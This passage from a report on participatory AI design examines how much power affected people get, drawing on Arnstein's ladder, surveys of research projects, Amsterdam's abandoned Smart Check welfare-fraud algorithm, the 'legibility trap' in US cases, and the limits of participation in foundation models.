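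The obvious objection is cost. The whole feminist network had C$2 million for three regions, which wouldn't build a small data centre. Far more modest projects have also proved hard. *The (Im)possibility of Autonomous Feminist Infrastructures* reflects on an attempt to build a prototype feminist server, a computer that a group runs for itself instead of renting space from a company. As the title suggests, the experiment left its builders unsure how autonomous such infrastructure can be.

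Pillai's proposal includes governments and trade rules, perhaps because volunteers can't be expected to build power stations. A state would then usually own the lower layers of the stack. A public data centre might charge DataGénero less than Amazon does, and it would be accountable to voters, but also to the government of the day. Queer and feminist groups have often needed protection from their own governments, so a feminist stack would need rules that guarantee access to groups the government dislikes, and courts willing to enforce them.

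## How much power participants get in AI projects

Most AI projects belong to companies, universities or public agencies, which decide how much power to share with the people they invite. Organisers can call a project participatory whether participants can veto decisions or only answer a questionnaire. Researchers have therefore devised scales for comparing projects, and have used them to count how often participants make important decisions.

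### Scales for judging participation

AI researchers still use Arnstein's ladder, which comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein based the ladder on what she had seen as chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme of the 1960s that paid cities to plan the renewal of poor neighbourhoods.

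| Rungs, from the bottom | What happens | Her name for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | Officials try to win people's support or correct their behaviour | Non-participation |
| Informing, consultation, placation | People hear about a plan and may comment or advise, but officials decide | Tokenism |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | People negotiate as partners, hold most of the seats or run the programme | Citizen power |

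Her example of informing is a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan.

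In Philadelphia, by contrast, community leaders threatened to protest when the city asked them to endorse a finished application of more than 400 pages. The city gave them time to rewrite the section on participation. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, over $20,000 a month to hire its own staff, and the power to hold up plans until the two sides had settled their differences. Arnstein counts this as partnership, because residents and officials had negotiated how to share the planning and the decisions. The city council kept a final veto, as city councils did in every Model Cities programme.

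She admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither officials nor residents agree among themselves. She also took seriously several objections to the top rung, community control. It may cost more, split up public services and let local opportunists take over, and officials may hand over a programme without enough money to run it.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) sort projects by their relationship with participants: participation as work, as consultation or as justice. Work includes labelling data for pay, but also solving an online picture puzzle to prove you are human, or carrying a phone whose movements help Google Maps predict traffic. Consultation means short projects, such as a workshop or a hackathon. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and the researchers doubt that a company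 selling AI products can manage one.

If work counts as participation, ImageNet was one of the most participatory projects in the history of AI. *Power to the People?* reports that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked pictures for this collection of about 14 million images, which many vision systems learned from. The workers had no say in the collection's purpose. Sloane and colleagues call such work participation to argue that the people who do it deserve pay and a chance to refuse. *Power to the People?* uses a stricter definition, under which nobody can participate without knowing it. Both papers object to the same treatment of these workers, but the stricter definition makes it harder for a company to advertise their labour as inclusion.

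Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions of participation, from Scandinavian design to the mathematics of voting, to define four modes. This is how each might look for the city's housing software:

| Mode | What applicants would do |
|---|---|
| Consult | Rank a list of criteria that the engineers wrote |
| Include | Discuss the criteria on that list and what each would mean in practice |
| Collaborate | Draft alternative designs with the engineers, from which the city chooses |
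| Own | Decide how the process runs and what comes out of it |

The framework applies the modes separately to why people take part, what is open to discussion, who is involved and how they take part. A project can therefore collaborate with participants on the screen layout while only consulting them about the project's purpose. The framework doesn't require every project to aim for ownership.

### What 80 research papers let people decide

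Delgado and colleagues then searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for papers that described using participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80, on subjects from education to content moderation, and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| People could shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
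| Researchers asked people about their preferences or values | 68 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| People could influence the model | 8 |
| People helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |
| People could rule out AI | 0 |

The interface includes how a program explains its results. In the housing project, applicants might help word the explanation of a low ranking but have no say in what lowers it.

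The zero is partly a result of the search, because a group that decided against AI would have had no AI system to describe, and its work probably wouldn't have become one of these papers. The figures for the model and the purpose are harder to dismiss. They depend on what researchers chose to report, but a researcher who let participants redefine a project would have had good reason to mention it.

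Other studies suggest that the people invited to participate are often not those most at risk. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 projects found their participants. Researchers usually did the recruiting, and mostly recruited the system's future users or people who supplied and labelled data. One project on a tool for healthcare workers left out patients.

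In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who bring participants into machine-learning projects. They looked for projects with a good reputation for collaboration, but even in these, organisers had trouble involving people affected by a system they don't use. One interviewee said the field was "nowhere near" having patients help to develop algorithms, and another asked whether people who only consume a product need to take part. Involving only the users of housing software, for example, would mean inviting caseworkers and leaving out applicants.

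In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, which listed a shift of decision-making power among the expected benefits of participation. But when they surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten, they found that companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with rules. Most survey respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the sample may not be typical of the industry.

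### Stand-ins for the people affected

Some projects didn't involve the affected people at all. Delgado and colleagues describe actors who played patients for a health-counselling chatbot, and teachers who played children to help design a robot. Teachers, however, don't see how children behave when no teacher is there. An interviewee from industry consulted colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, but admitted that employees of a technology company might be "strange in different ways".

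In other projects, design researchers spoke to the participants and told the engineers what they had learned. This can help people who don't know the technical language, but it also gives the researchers a lot of influence over what the engineers hear. One interviewee had hardly spoken to the participants in his or her own project.

A program can also act as a stand-in:

1. A participant looks at pairs of cases and chooses which should come first.
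2. The program learns which features affect her choices, and uses them to predict what she would choose in a new case.
3. When a real decision comes up, her program votes, alongside programs that learned from other participants.

There can be a good reason to have a program vote on participants' behalf. One interviewee worked on a system that allocated resources through volunteers, who had only about a minute for each decision. Nobody could have voted on a hundred of these a day. But participants' priorities changed while they were making the comparisons. Some wanted resources close to home at first, then wondered whether they should give more weight to poverty. A program trained on their early answers would have kept voting for views they no longer held, unless someone asked them again.

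Synthetic user research goes further than the voting program, because a language model invents the participants. The voting program at least copies a particular person, who can check it, correct it or withdraw. A language model that answers as "a homeless applicant" represents nobody in particular, so nobody can complain that it misrepresented them. Designers might reasonably use such a model to practise an interview or catch an obvious omission before they take up real applicants' time.

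### Why the atlas looks more hopeful

In Mushkani's 2026 atlas of participatory AI, participants appear to have much more power than in the research papers. Of its 131 projects, 39 are community-led, the largest category, and only 6 are public consultations. People helped choose the problem in 85 projects (65 percent), while only 10 percent of projects in the research papers let them shape the scope and purpose.

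The difference comes mainly from Mushkani's strict definition. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so its sample favors projects that give participants more power. Many of the 80 projects in the earlier study might not have qualified.

The two collections also draw on different sources. The 80 papers appeared at computing conferences, where authors have to present a system or a method. The atlas draws on public registers, research pages and organisations' own websites, including five records each from the sites of the A+ Alliance and Masakhane, networks that exist to give communities more control. Half of the projects are in North America or Europe, partly because projects there are easier to find online. Mushkani warns against treating the atlas as a census, and it isn't evidence that participation improved between 2023 and 2026.

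A documented way to influence decisions also doesn't prove that anyone used it successfully. An entry in a city's public register of algorithms could qualify if it described some form of oversight, even if residents' complaints had never changed anything. Mushkani gave 98 projects the top grade for evidence and marked 24 for further review. These labels describe how well public sources support each entry, and the people running a well-documented project can still ignore those they consult.

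In both studies, participants rarely had a role in shaping the model itself. People took part in training in 16 of the atlas's projects (12 percent) and in model development in 9 (7 percent), close to the 10 percent of research papers in which they could influence the model. Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees explained that they had few reliable tools for involving people without technical training at this stage, and some thought the stage mattered less than earlier ones. One said, "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there."

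The feminicide projects partly support this, since activists there had most of their influence through the examples and labels. But engineers also make moral choices when they develop a model. For the housing software, they would decide whether missing one urgent case is worse than wrongly moving five others up the list. Applicants can have an opinion on that without understanding the mathematics.

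### Deadlines, funding and law

Organisers often want to share more power than they do. Delgado and colleagues' interviewees described having to scale back their plans. University researchers needed to publish quickly, win grants and fit projects into a semester, while researchers in companies had to meet targets set by senior managers. One interviewee, who worked on social welfare, pointed out that the children affected by a system had no part in decisions about it because the law doesn't consider children capable of making such decisions. Sloane and colleagues add that worries about intellectual property can stop a company from forming a long partnership with outsiders.

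Funders can decide what a project is about before anyone else can. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services about 14 "AI for social good" projects. One organisation had sent a technology company several ideas for a grant. The company chose one that wasn't the organisation's priority and paid for three months of help from a student team. The students built a language model to analyse policy documents, and the project led to a publication, but the money had run out, so the organisation never used the model.

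Only two of the 14 projects had reached the people they were for. One was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions, and the other helped government agencies to detect misinformation during elections. Some of the other projects were still running. Lin and colleagues emphasise that in both deployed projects the organisation had started the project and helped to choose the solution. But interviewees had started seven of the 14 projects on their organisations' behalf, and five of those hadn't been deployed. None of the other seven had been deployed either. Leading a project from the start may well improve its chances, though the numbers are too small to be sure, and it doesn't solve the problem of money.

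Participation also faces a longer-term financial obstacle. Software companies make their largest profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost. Sloane and colleagues point out that participation doesn't get cheaper in this way, because what people in one place need may not suit people in another. A company that consults carefully in one city therefore has a strong incentive not to repeat the process in others.

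### The burden on participants

Participants also give up time and money to take part. In the Model Cities programme, some residents went to three to five meetings a week, and most didn't know that they could claim for babysitting and travel. Arnstein quotes a woman who was tired of surveys because they kept her from doing her washing while the interviewer earned $3 an hour.

Organisations that work with AI researchers do a lot of work that outsiders rarely notice. In Lin and colleagues' study, one organisation measured grass at about a thousand points so that a model could learn to judge grassland quality from satellite data. Another was testing a phone service for mothers and first had to win their trust, because scams had made people afraid to give out their numbers. An organisation that worked on Indigenous languages wondered whether to let its university partner lead a grant application,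 since universities were more likely to win.

Participants also have to learn enough about a system to judge it. *Power to the People?* warns that open invitations tend to miss the people who are worst off, including those who don't read well, have no spare time or don't know the right people. Caring duties were one of the main reasons people dropped out of the Cape Town workshops. Unpaid evening meetings are therefore likely to exclude many of the women technofeminists most want designers to hear from.

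Money can solve part of this problem. Philadelphia's residents' organisation paid its leaders $7 a meeting, and it could hire planners to read the documents for them. Pay doesn't give people more time, though, and some will sensibly prefer to send a representative they trust.

One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation was impossible because people would have to come to the office and make every decision with the designers. The researchers point out that this is a straw man. The Örebro railway workers had power over their project without attending every technical meeting, because their union could stop it.

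### Is a little participation better than none?

Several interviewees defended limited participation as better than nothing. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought getting closer to what people need was still worthwhile.

Arnstein is scornful of consultation, but she gives a good example of it working. Planners in Denver noticed that local shops were overcharging poor residents, and proposed classes to make them better consumers. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to replace the classes with new credit institutions. The residents had no formal power over the plan, but consulting them made it much better. If the only reason for participation is to learn what people know, consultation was enough in this case.

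Critics reply that consultation can also make a bad decision look legitimate. Arnstein observed that it lets officials claim to have considered all sides, even if only some sides benefit. *Power to the People?* gives a colonial precedent from the 1920s, when British officials in Africa ruled through local chiefs, whose involvement made the empire's authority look like local government. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, raises the same concern about participation that does not redistribute authority.

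This is the main worry behind the term "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues apply it to several fields, including urban planning. A city may require workshops before it grants a permit, and the experts may then ignore what people tell them. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) focuses more on AI projects that appear inclusive but mainly use participants as cheap or free annotators.

A small consultation is participation-washing only if the organisers misrepresent it. For example, a company that surveys 200 users can honestly call that a survey, but it misleads people if it says it designed the product with the community. Mushkani suggests asking what the organisers documented about who took part, at which stage, and how their contributions could affect decisions. Organisers could also announce beforehand what they have already decided, and publish afterwards which suggestions they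 rejected and why.

Honesty doesn't answer every objection. Delgado and colleagues think some participation is worse than none, because it exploits people, strengthens those who already dominate a community or takes the place of something better. For example, if a tenants' group asked for a veto over the housing software, the council could reply that it had already involved tenants through its two-hour workshop. *Power to the People?* adds that consultation by a private company can't replace a democratic decision, especially in areas like law enforcement, where people can't opt out.

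Who attends a weak consultation greatly affects whether it blocks a stronger one. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished proposal to a large and mostly hostile crowd, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and called this participation in planning. The meeting angered residents enough that they demanded control. Their neighbourhood corporation later won 11 of the 21 seats on the planning board and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant.

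Arnstein estimates that about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power with residents to a significant degree, all but one of them under pressure from angry residents. Those residents lived near one another, had their own organisations and could complain to the federal agency that was paying. People who use an app, or who are refused a loan by an algorithm, may never meet anyone else in the same position.

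## When affected people say no to a system

Unlike most people assessed by an algorithm, welfare recipients in Amsterdam had an official council to represent them. In March 2022, the council told the city to stop developing a program that would flag suspicious benefit applications. This was a refusal, meaning that an affected community decided a system should not go ahead, rather than asking for improvements.

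Refusal is the hardest test of community-led design because organisers can grant almost any other request and still get their system. In the housing example, the city could let applicants reword the form, remove a variable or choose how the program explains a ranking, and it would still have a ranking program. Applicants who can only improve the program have no say in whether the city builds it. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied let people rule out AI.

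### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam called its program Smart Check. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of it, along with test results, and reported on it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every benefits application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can delay money that people need. When staff began designing Smart Check in 2019, they wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. They predicted it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

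They also knew how badly such programs could go wrong. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. Its designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid details like postcodes that might stand in for them. Lighthouse Reports explains in a separate account of its methods that applications scoring above 0.56 were sent for investigation. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type that lets people see how each piece of information changes the score. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce the investigators' prejudices.

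### The council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from groups that represented them. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and returned for two more meetings, but they did not persuade the members. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

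The council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. On its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the city lists three concerns behind this advice.

| What the council told the city | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of risk is discriminatory | Removed age and other variables |
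| Processing everyone's data to catch a few irregularities is disproportionate | Took more care to show that it used the data responsibly, but kept the method |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Put Smart Check on a public register in 2023, but told the elected city council only in the month it had set for the pilot |
| The experiment should stop | Continued |

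The city treated the refusal as a list of faults to fix. That worked for the complaint about age, but no choice of variables could answer the complaint about proportion. The council pointed out that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so nearly everyone whose data went through the program would be innocent. The city could reasonably reply that Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a government list of algorithms, the city also said it wanted to keep people from receiving money they weren't due and running up debts.

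Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, but those feelings don't invalidate their refusal, since any group asked whether a program should go ahead will include people with firm views.

### What the tests found

City analysts ran the first version in May 2022 and found it biased against migrants and men. They also tested the caseworkers, which few public bodies do, and found the opposite biases. To correct the model, they changed the weight of past cases in its training. For example, cases of Western applicants with real errors counted for more, and similar cases of non-Western applicants counted for less.

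| | More wrongly flagged, by nationality | More wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version | Non-Dutch, by 30 percent | Men, by 14 percent |
| Corrected version, in tests | Roughly equal | Men, as before |
| Corrected version, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 percent |

These comparisons depend on what counts as fair. The first version flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to face a needless investigation, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong (39.6 percent against 33.3 percent). The city chose to equalise the rate of needless investigations because of the harm they do. As Lighthouse Reports points out, improving one measure of fairness made others worse, and the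 correction for nationality also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised the problem of intersectional fairness. He warned that the corrected model could treat migrants equally overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

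The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications during the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The feminicide alerts had a similar problem. More than half of this model's training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it's less clear what would have fixed the new biases.

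The city gives a more favourable account on its research website. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side.

### What the refusal achieved

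In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't rule out that Smart Check discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, though it had never kept an exact total.

The city dropped the system 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to, but probably because the pilot found bias, not because the council had objected. Without that finding, the city would presumably have continued, even if the council still thought the system was disproportionate. The council's advice had improved the model but hadn't settled whether the city should use one.

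Stopping also had a downside, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet replied that her group had always said the existing system was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants.

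People could refuse Smart Check without refusing every algorithm. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build one to find people who qualified for benefits but hadn't applied. In an October 2023 letter, the municipality argued that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable, citing cars that scan whether drivers have paid for parking (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). That is a fair answer to someone who objects to all algorithms, but it doesn't justify using one to choose welfare applicants for investigation.

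The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found it wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published decision doesn't mention Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor a year later. The city executive appoints its six to twelve members and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but doesn't have to follow it. The city promises the new body more help with its work. Former members of the Participation Council, including those who said no to Smart Check, can't join, which the city says gives other people a turn.

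Since June 2026, Dutch public bodies have had more guidance on judging whether a profiling algorithm is fair, in a guideline described in TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026). But Amsterdam had already tested for fairness at length. The Participation Council also asked whether catching a small number of irregularities justified scoring people at all, which no one can answer by testing error rates.

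### What benefit recipients think of AI

The fifteen council members may not have been typical of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. No survey of those recipients shows whether they were, but *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with other people in the United States and Britain, in three studies with 3,249 participants in total.

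In the first study, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, imagined an application for benefits that would take a public servant eight weeks. An AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more people. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error rate, participants gave a number from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as someone in the other group (claimants or non-claimants) would.

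Claimants' answers were on average 5.9 points less favourable to AI than non-claimants'. Non-claimants who tried to predict claimants' views overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points.

The second study, with 1,462 people in Britain, concerned Universal Credit, a benefit nearly half of them received. The gap between the groups was almost the same, at 5.7 points. This time participants earned 3 pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still guessed 4.2 points too high. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were only 0.9 points too low, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits, didn't detectably improve non-claimants' guesses.

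Telling people they could appeal to a human did not significantly change their preferences. In both groups, the less people liked a particular AI program, the more they expected its use to reduce their trust in the government.

In the third study, 800 Americans repeatedly chose between two AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to accuracy, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. A welfare office that advertises faster decisions may therefore overestimate how much claimants value speed.

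These results fit the claim in standpoint theory that people with less power often understand those above them better than those above understand them, as Collins argued about domestic workers. But the differences were only about six points on a 100-point scale, and the choices were hypothetical. The studies also didn't show that claimants would refuse AI altogether. Dong and colleagues learned through a survey what non-claimants couldn't guess, so a city could use surveys as an alternative to participation. Claimants who have a right to a say would still have reason to object if a survey replaced them.

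### The legibility trap

Amsterdam's officials invited criticism and acted on some of it, but not on the most serious part. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena offer a general explanation for this pattern, the "legibility trap". They take the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify people and places into categories that officials can administer.

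The trap has three parts. An agency can account only for what it has recorded. It chooses the categories for its records before it meets the public. And the demands that would most limit its power, such as a demand not to deploy a system, don't fit those categories. Suppose the city records comments on its housing software under "accuracy", "privacy" and "ease of use". An applicant who says that nobody should rank homeless people may appear in the report as someone with a concern about accuracy, or only as one of thirty people who attended. The official who writes the report needn't intend this. On this view, better meetings won't help, because the categories are set before the meetings start.

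Pandey and Saxena looked for the trap in 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, laws and news reports, about three American systems. For each document, they noted who spoke, how officials described the public's contribution and justified their own decisions, where the public's views appeared, and what was missing that other sources included.

Their first case was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, it has scored families for risk when someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. The participants it identified were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows a family taking part. At community meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect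 new data, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had.

Researchers who later talked to affected families heard a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection as a reason to change the design. The county's ethical reviewers focused on accuracy and saw serious ethical problems in not using the most accurate tool available. Accuracy matters to families too, but even a tool that predicts investigations or removals very well doesn't settle whether the county should count poverty against them.

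The second case was facial recognition in Detroit, where the police signed a contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council hearing in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said the police were using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract anyway. Councilmember James Tate defended his vote by saying victims of crime wanted every available tool. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, his defence treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

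After years of campaigning, Detroit passed a law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. But the police can go ahead without either in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what counts as exigent. Petty, who had described herself as "beyond exhausted", called this a slippery slope. Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people to speak and never giving them a real answer harms them, whatever the technology does. This seems plausible, but one organiser's exhaustion doesn't show how common the harm is, or whether it came from the lack of an answer or from the ordinary strain of a long campaign.

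### Oakland's rule and its limits

Oakland is their example of a partial escape. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a campaign against a surveillance centre at the port. The commission has to review surveillance technology before the city council can approve it, and the council also has to find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected.

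In Allegheny, by contrast, the county decided to hold meetings and then described them in its own publications. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that set Oakland apart: the law allows a binding refusal, the reviewers are independent of the police, the police must justify the technology, and they must report on it every year.

The protections still depended on the commission's nine volunteer members, who had no full-time staff to collect information. A lawsuit accused the police and the City Attorney's Office of withholding documents the commission had requested. Two of the nine seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025).

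A more important limit is that only the city council's refusal is binding, not the commission's. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read licence plates. Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025) reports that members worried about who might get the data. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data against immigrants and people seeking abortions or gender-affirming care.

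More than 100 people signed up to speak when the plate reader proposal reached an Oakland council committee in November, and most of them opposed it. The committee split 2–2, and Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025) reported that the proposal would go no further. But another committee put it on the full council's agenda, and the council approved it 7–1 in December. Local News Matters reported that the two-year contract covered 290 plate readers and that the council added five independent audits and stronger limits on sharing data outside California.

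The commission had therefore influenced the conditions of the contract without being able to stop it, much as the Participation Council had in Amsterdam. Oakland's advantage was that elected politicians had to vote in public, with the commission's objection in front of them, before the new contract began. The commission doesn't always oppose the police, and minutes show that in April 2026 its members used the same test of costs and benefits to support a police surveillance report (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

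### How far the explanation goes

The three cases can't show how common the legibility trap is, because Pandey and Saxena chose them for their differences. That is a reasonable way to develop an idea, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the idea outside the United States. Their reading also depends on judgement. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish a measure of how often they had agreed. They disagreed most about how to separate the way the documents described public input from what the documents left out, a distinction central to their argument.

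Some of the evidence also has a simpler explanation. In Allegheny, families apparently weren't at the meetings, so the county may have had no objection from them to leave out of its records. In Detroit, the account of Petty's speech comes from a radio station's report of a public hearing. Councillors heard a clear demand to end the contract and voted against that demand, and better categories in the minutes wouldn't have changed their minds.

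Amsterdam wasn't one of the three cases, so it provides a useful check. On its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the city states plainly that the Participation Council wanted it to stop. But the development team then used the council's advice to remove variables, and another page on the site calls the council's contribution "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. This suggests that officials can record a refusal accurately and still turn it into design advice.

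Pandey and Saxena say they would be wrong if a well-designed participatory process had held a public AI system in use to account without any outside legal authority. They found no such case in the research they reviewed. Smart Check isn't one either, since the city never used it beyond the pilot and the council's advice wasn't binding. The test is helpful, though people could still argue over how much accountability is enough.

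### Should a community have a veto?

If institutions can easily accept advice without acting on it, one remedy is to let affected people block a system outright. The main democratic objection is that a community group answers at most to its own members, not to everyone as an elected council does. Taxpayers who fund welfare, for example, also have an interest in who receives it. A small group with a permanent veto could block a policy that most voters supported, and voters could not remove the group.

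When a system is refused, other people may also lose something they need. At the Oakland hearing, a Vietnamese immigrant named Tuan Ngo said the cameras protected immigrant businesses from crime. The city had 509 police officers, though a study had recommended 877. In comments published by the City of Oakland, one resident supported the cameras as a cheap way to deter and solve crimes until the city had enough police. Another urged the council to trust the privacy commission. The decision affects immigrants who fear robbery, immigrants who fear deportation, and people who fear both, so giving "the community" a veto doesn't settle whose fear should count for more.

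A veto also leaves existing practice in place. If Smart Check had worked as its designers hoped, fewer innocent people would have faced investigators. Blocking it would have protected applicants from the program's mistakes but left them exposed to mistakes by caseworkers.

Supporters of a veto can reply that it would often overrule a decision elected politicians hadn't made. Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check after years of work on the system, and councillor Elisabeth IJmker complained that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. Detroit's police signed their first contract without a vote. In such cases a veto would check unelected officials and could give elected ones a chance to decide.

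Supporters of a veto can also point out that majorities are poor judges of what a minority wants, which Dong and colleagues found even when they paid people for correct guesses. Democracies already protect some interests from majority votes, including through constitutional rights and the right to refuse medical treatment. But these protections usually cover a person's own body, property or liberty, whereas a veto over a public system also determines what happens to other people.

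This objection is weaker for some systems than for others. Smart Check acted almost entirely on benefit applicants, and everyone else's interest in it was mainly financial. Oakland's cameras record nearly everyone who drives past, and may help robbery victims. Benefit applicants therefore have a better claim to block a scoring program than any one group has to block the cameras.

A temporary veto would address many of the concerns on both sides. The affected group could halt a project until elected representatives had voted on it in public and answered the objection in writing. The Philadelphia residents Arnstein described had a similar power to hold up plans while they negotiated with the city. In Amsterdam, a temporary veto would have forced a debate in spring 2022, before the city spent another year on development and ran real applications through the model. The group would need its own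 staff and access to documents, or officials could wait for volunteers to tire. It could still lose, as Oakland's commission did, and a power to delay wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to refuse a system that judges them.

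## Participation in general-purpose AI models

Amsterdam's welfare recipients knew what they were refusing, because Smart Check did one job in one city. A single general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may help a pupil with an essay, summarise a doctor's notes and draft a letter refusing someone housing. Engineers call these foundation models, because other developers build products on top of them. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and others are affected by decisions made with a model's help. There is no single affected community, and nobody can list all the uses in advance.

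### Why the usual methods strain

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders face a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far they can directly shape a foundation model. Harini Suresh had earlier worked on the feminicide email alerts, where activists could help choose the training examples. A foundation model, by contrast, learns from billions of words that the people it affects rarely see.

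One reason for the ceiling is that these models are meant to work everywhere, while participants in a design project usually contribute what they know about a particular place or task. A teacher can say a lot about how an AI tutor would affect her class. But her teaching experience won't help much if a company asks her whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

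The other reason is that a few companies control the training. They answer to shareholders, they are seldom liable for what other people do with their models, and they risk bad publicity if they let critics take part. Publishing a model's code and data would help people inspect it, but few organisations could afford to train or run one, and whoever trained it would still decide what went into it. Governments could change the companies' incentives by making them liable for more of the harm done with their models. That would address only half the problem, because a model meant for every use would still belong to no particular community.

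Suresh and colleagues applied Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation to the ways companies collect human input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters choose the better of two answers and the company trains the model on their choices. The raters' role is only consultation. In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model misbehave and may discuss their findings with the developers, who decide what to fix. Some companies also let people propose rules for a model, but those people have no say in whether it is built or how it is used.

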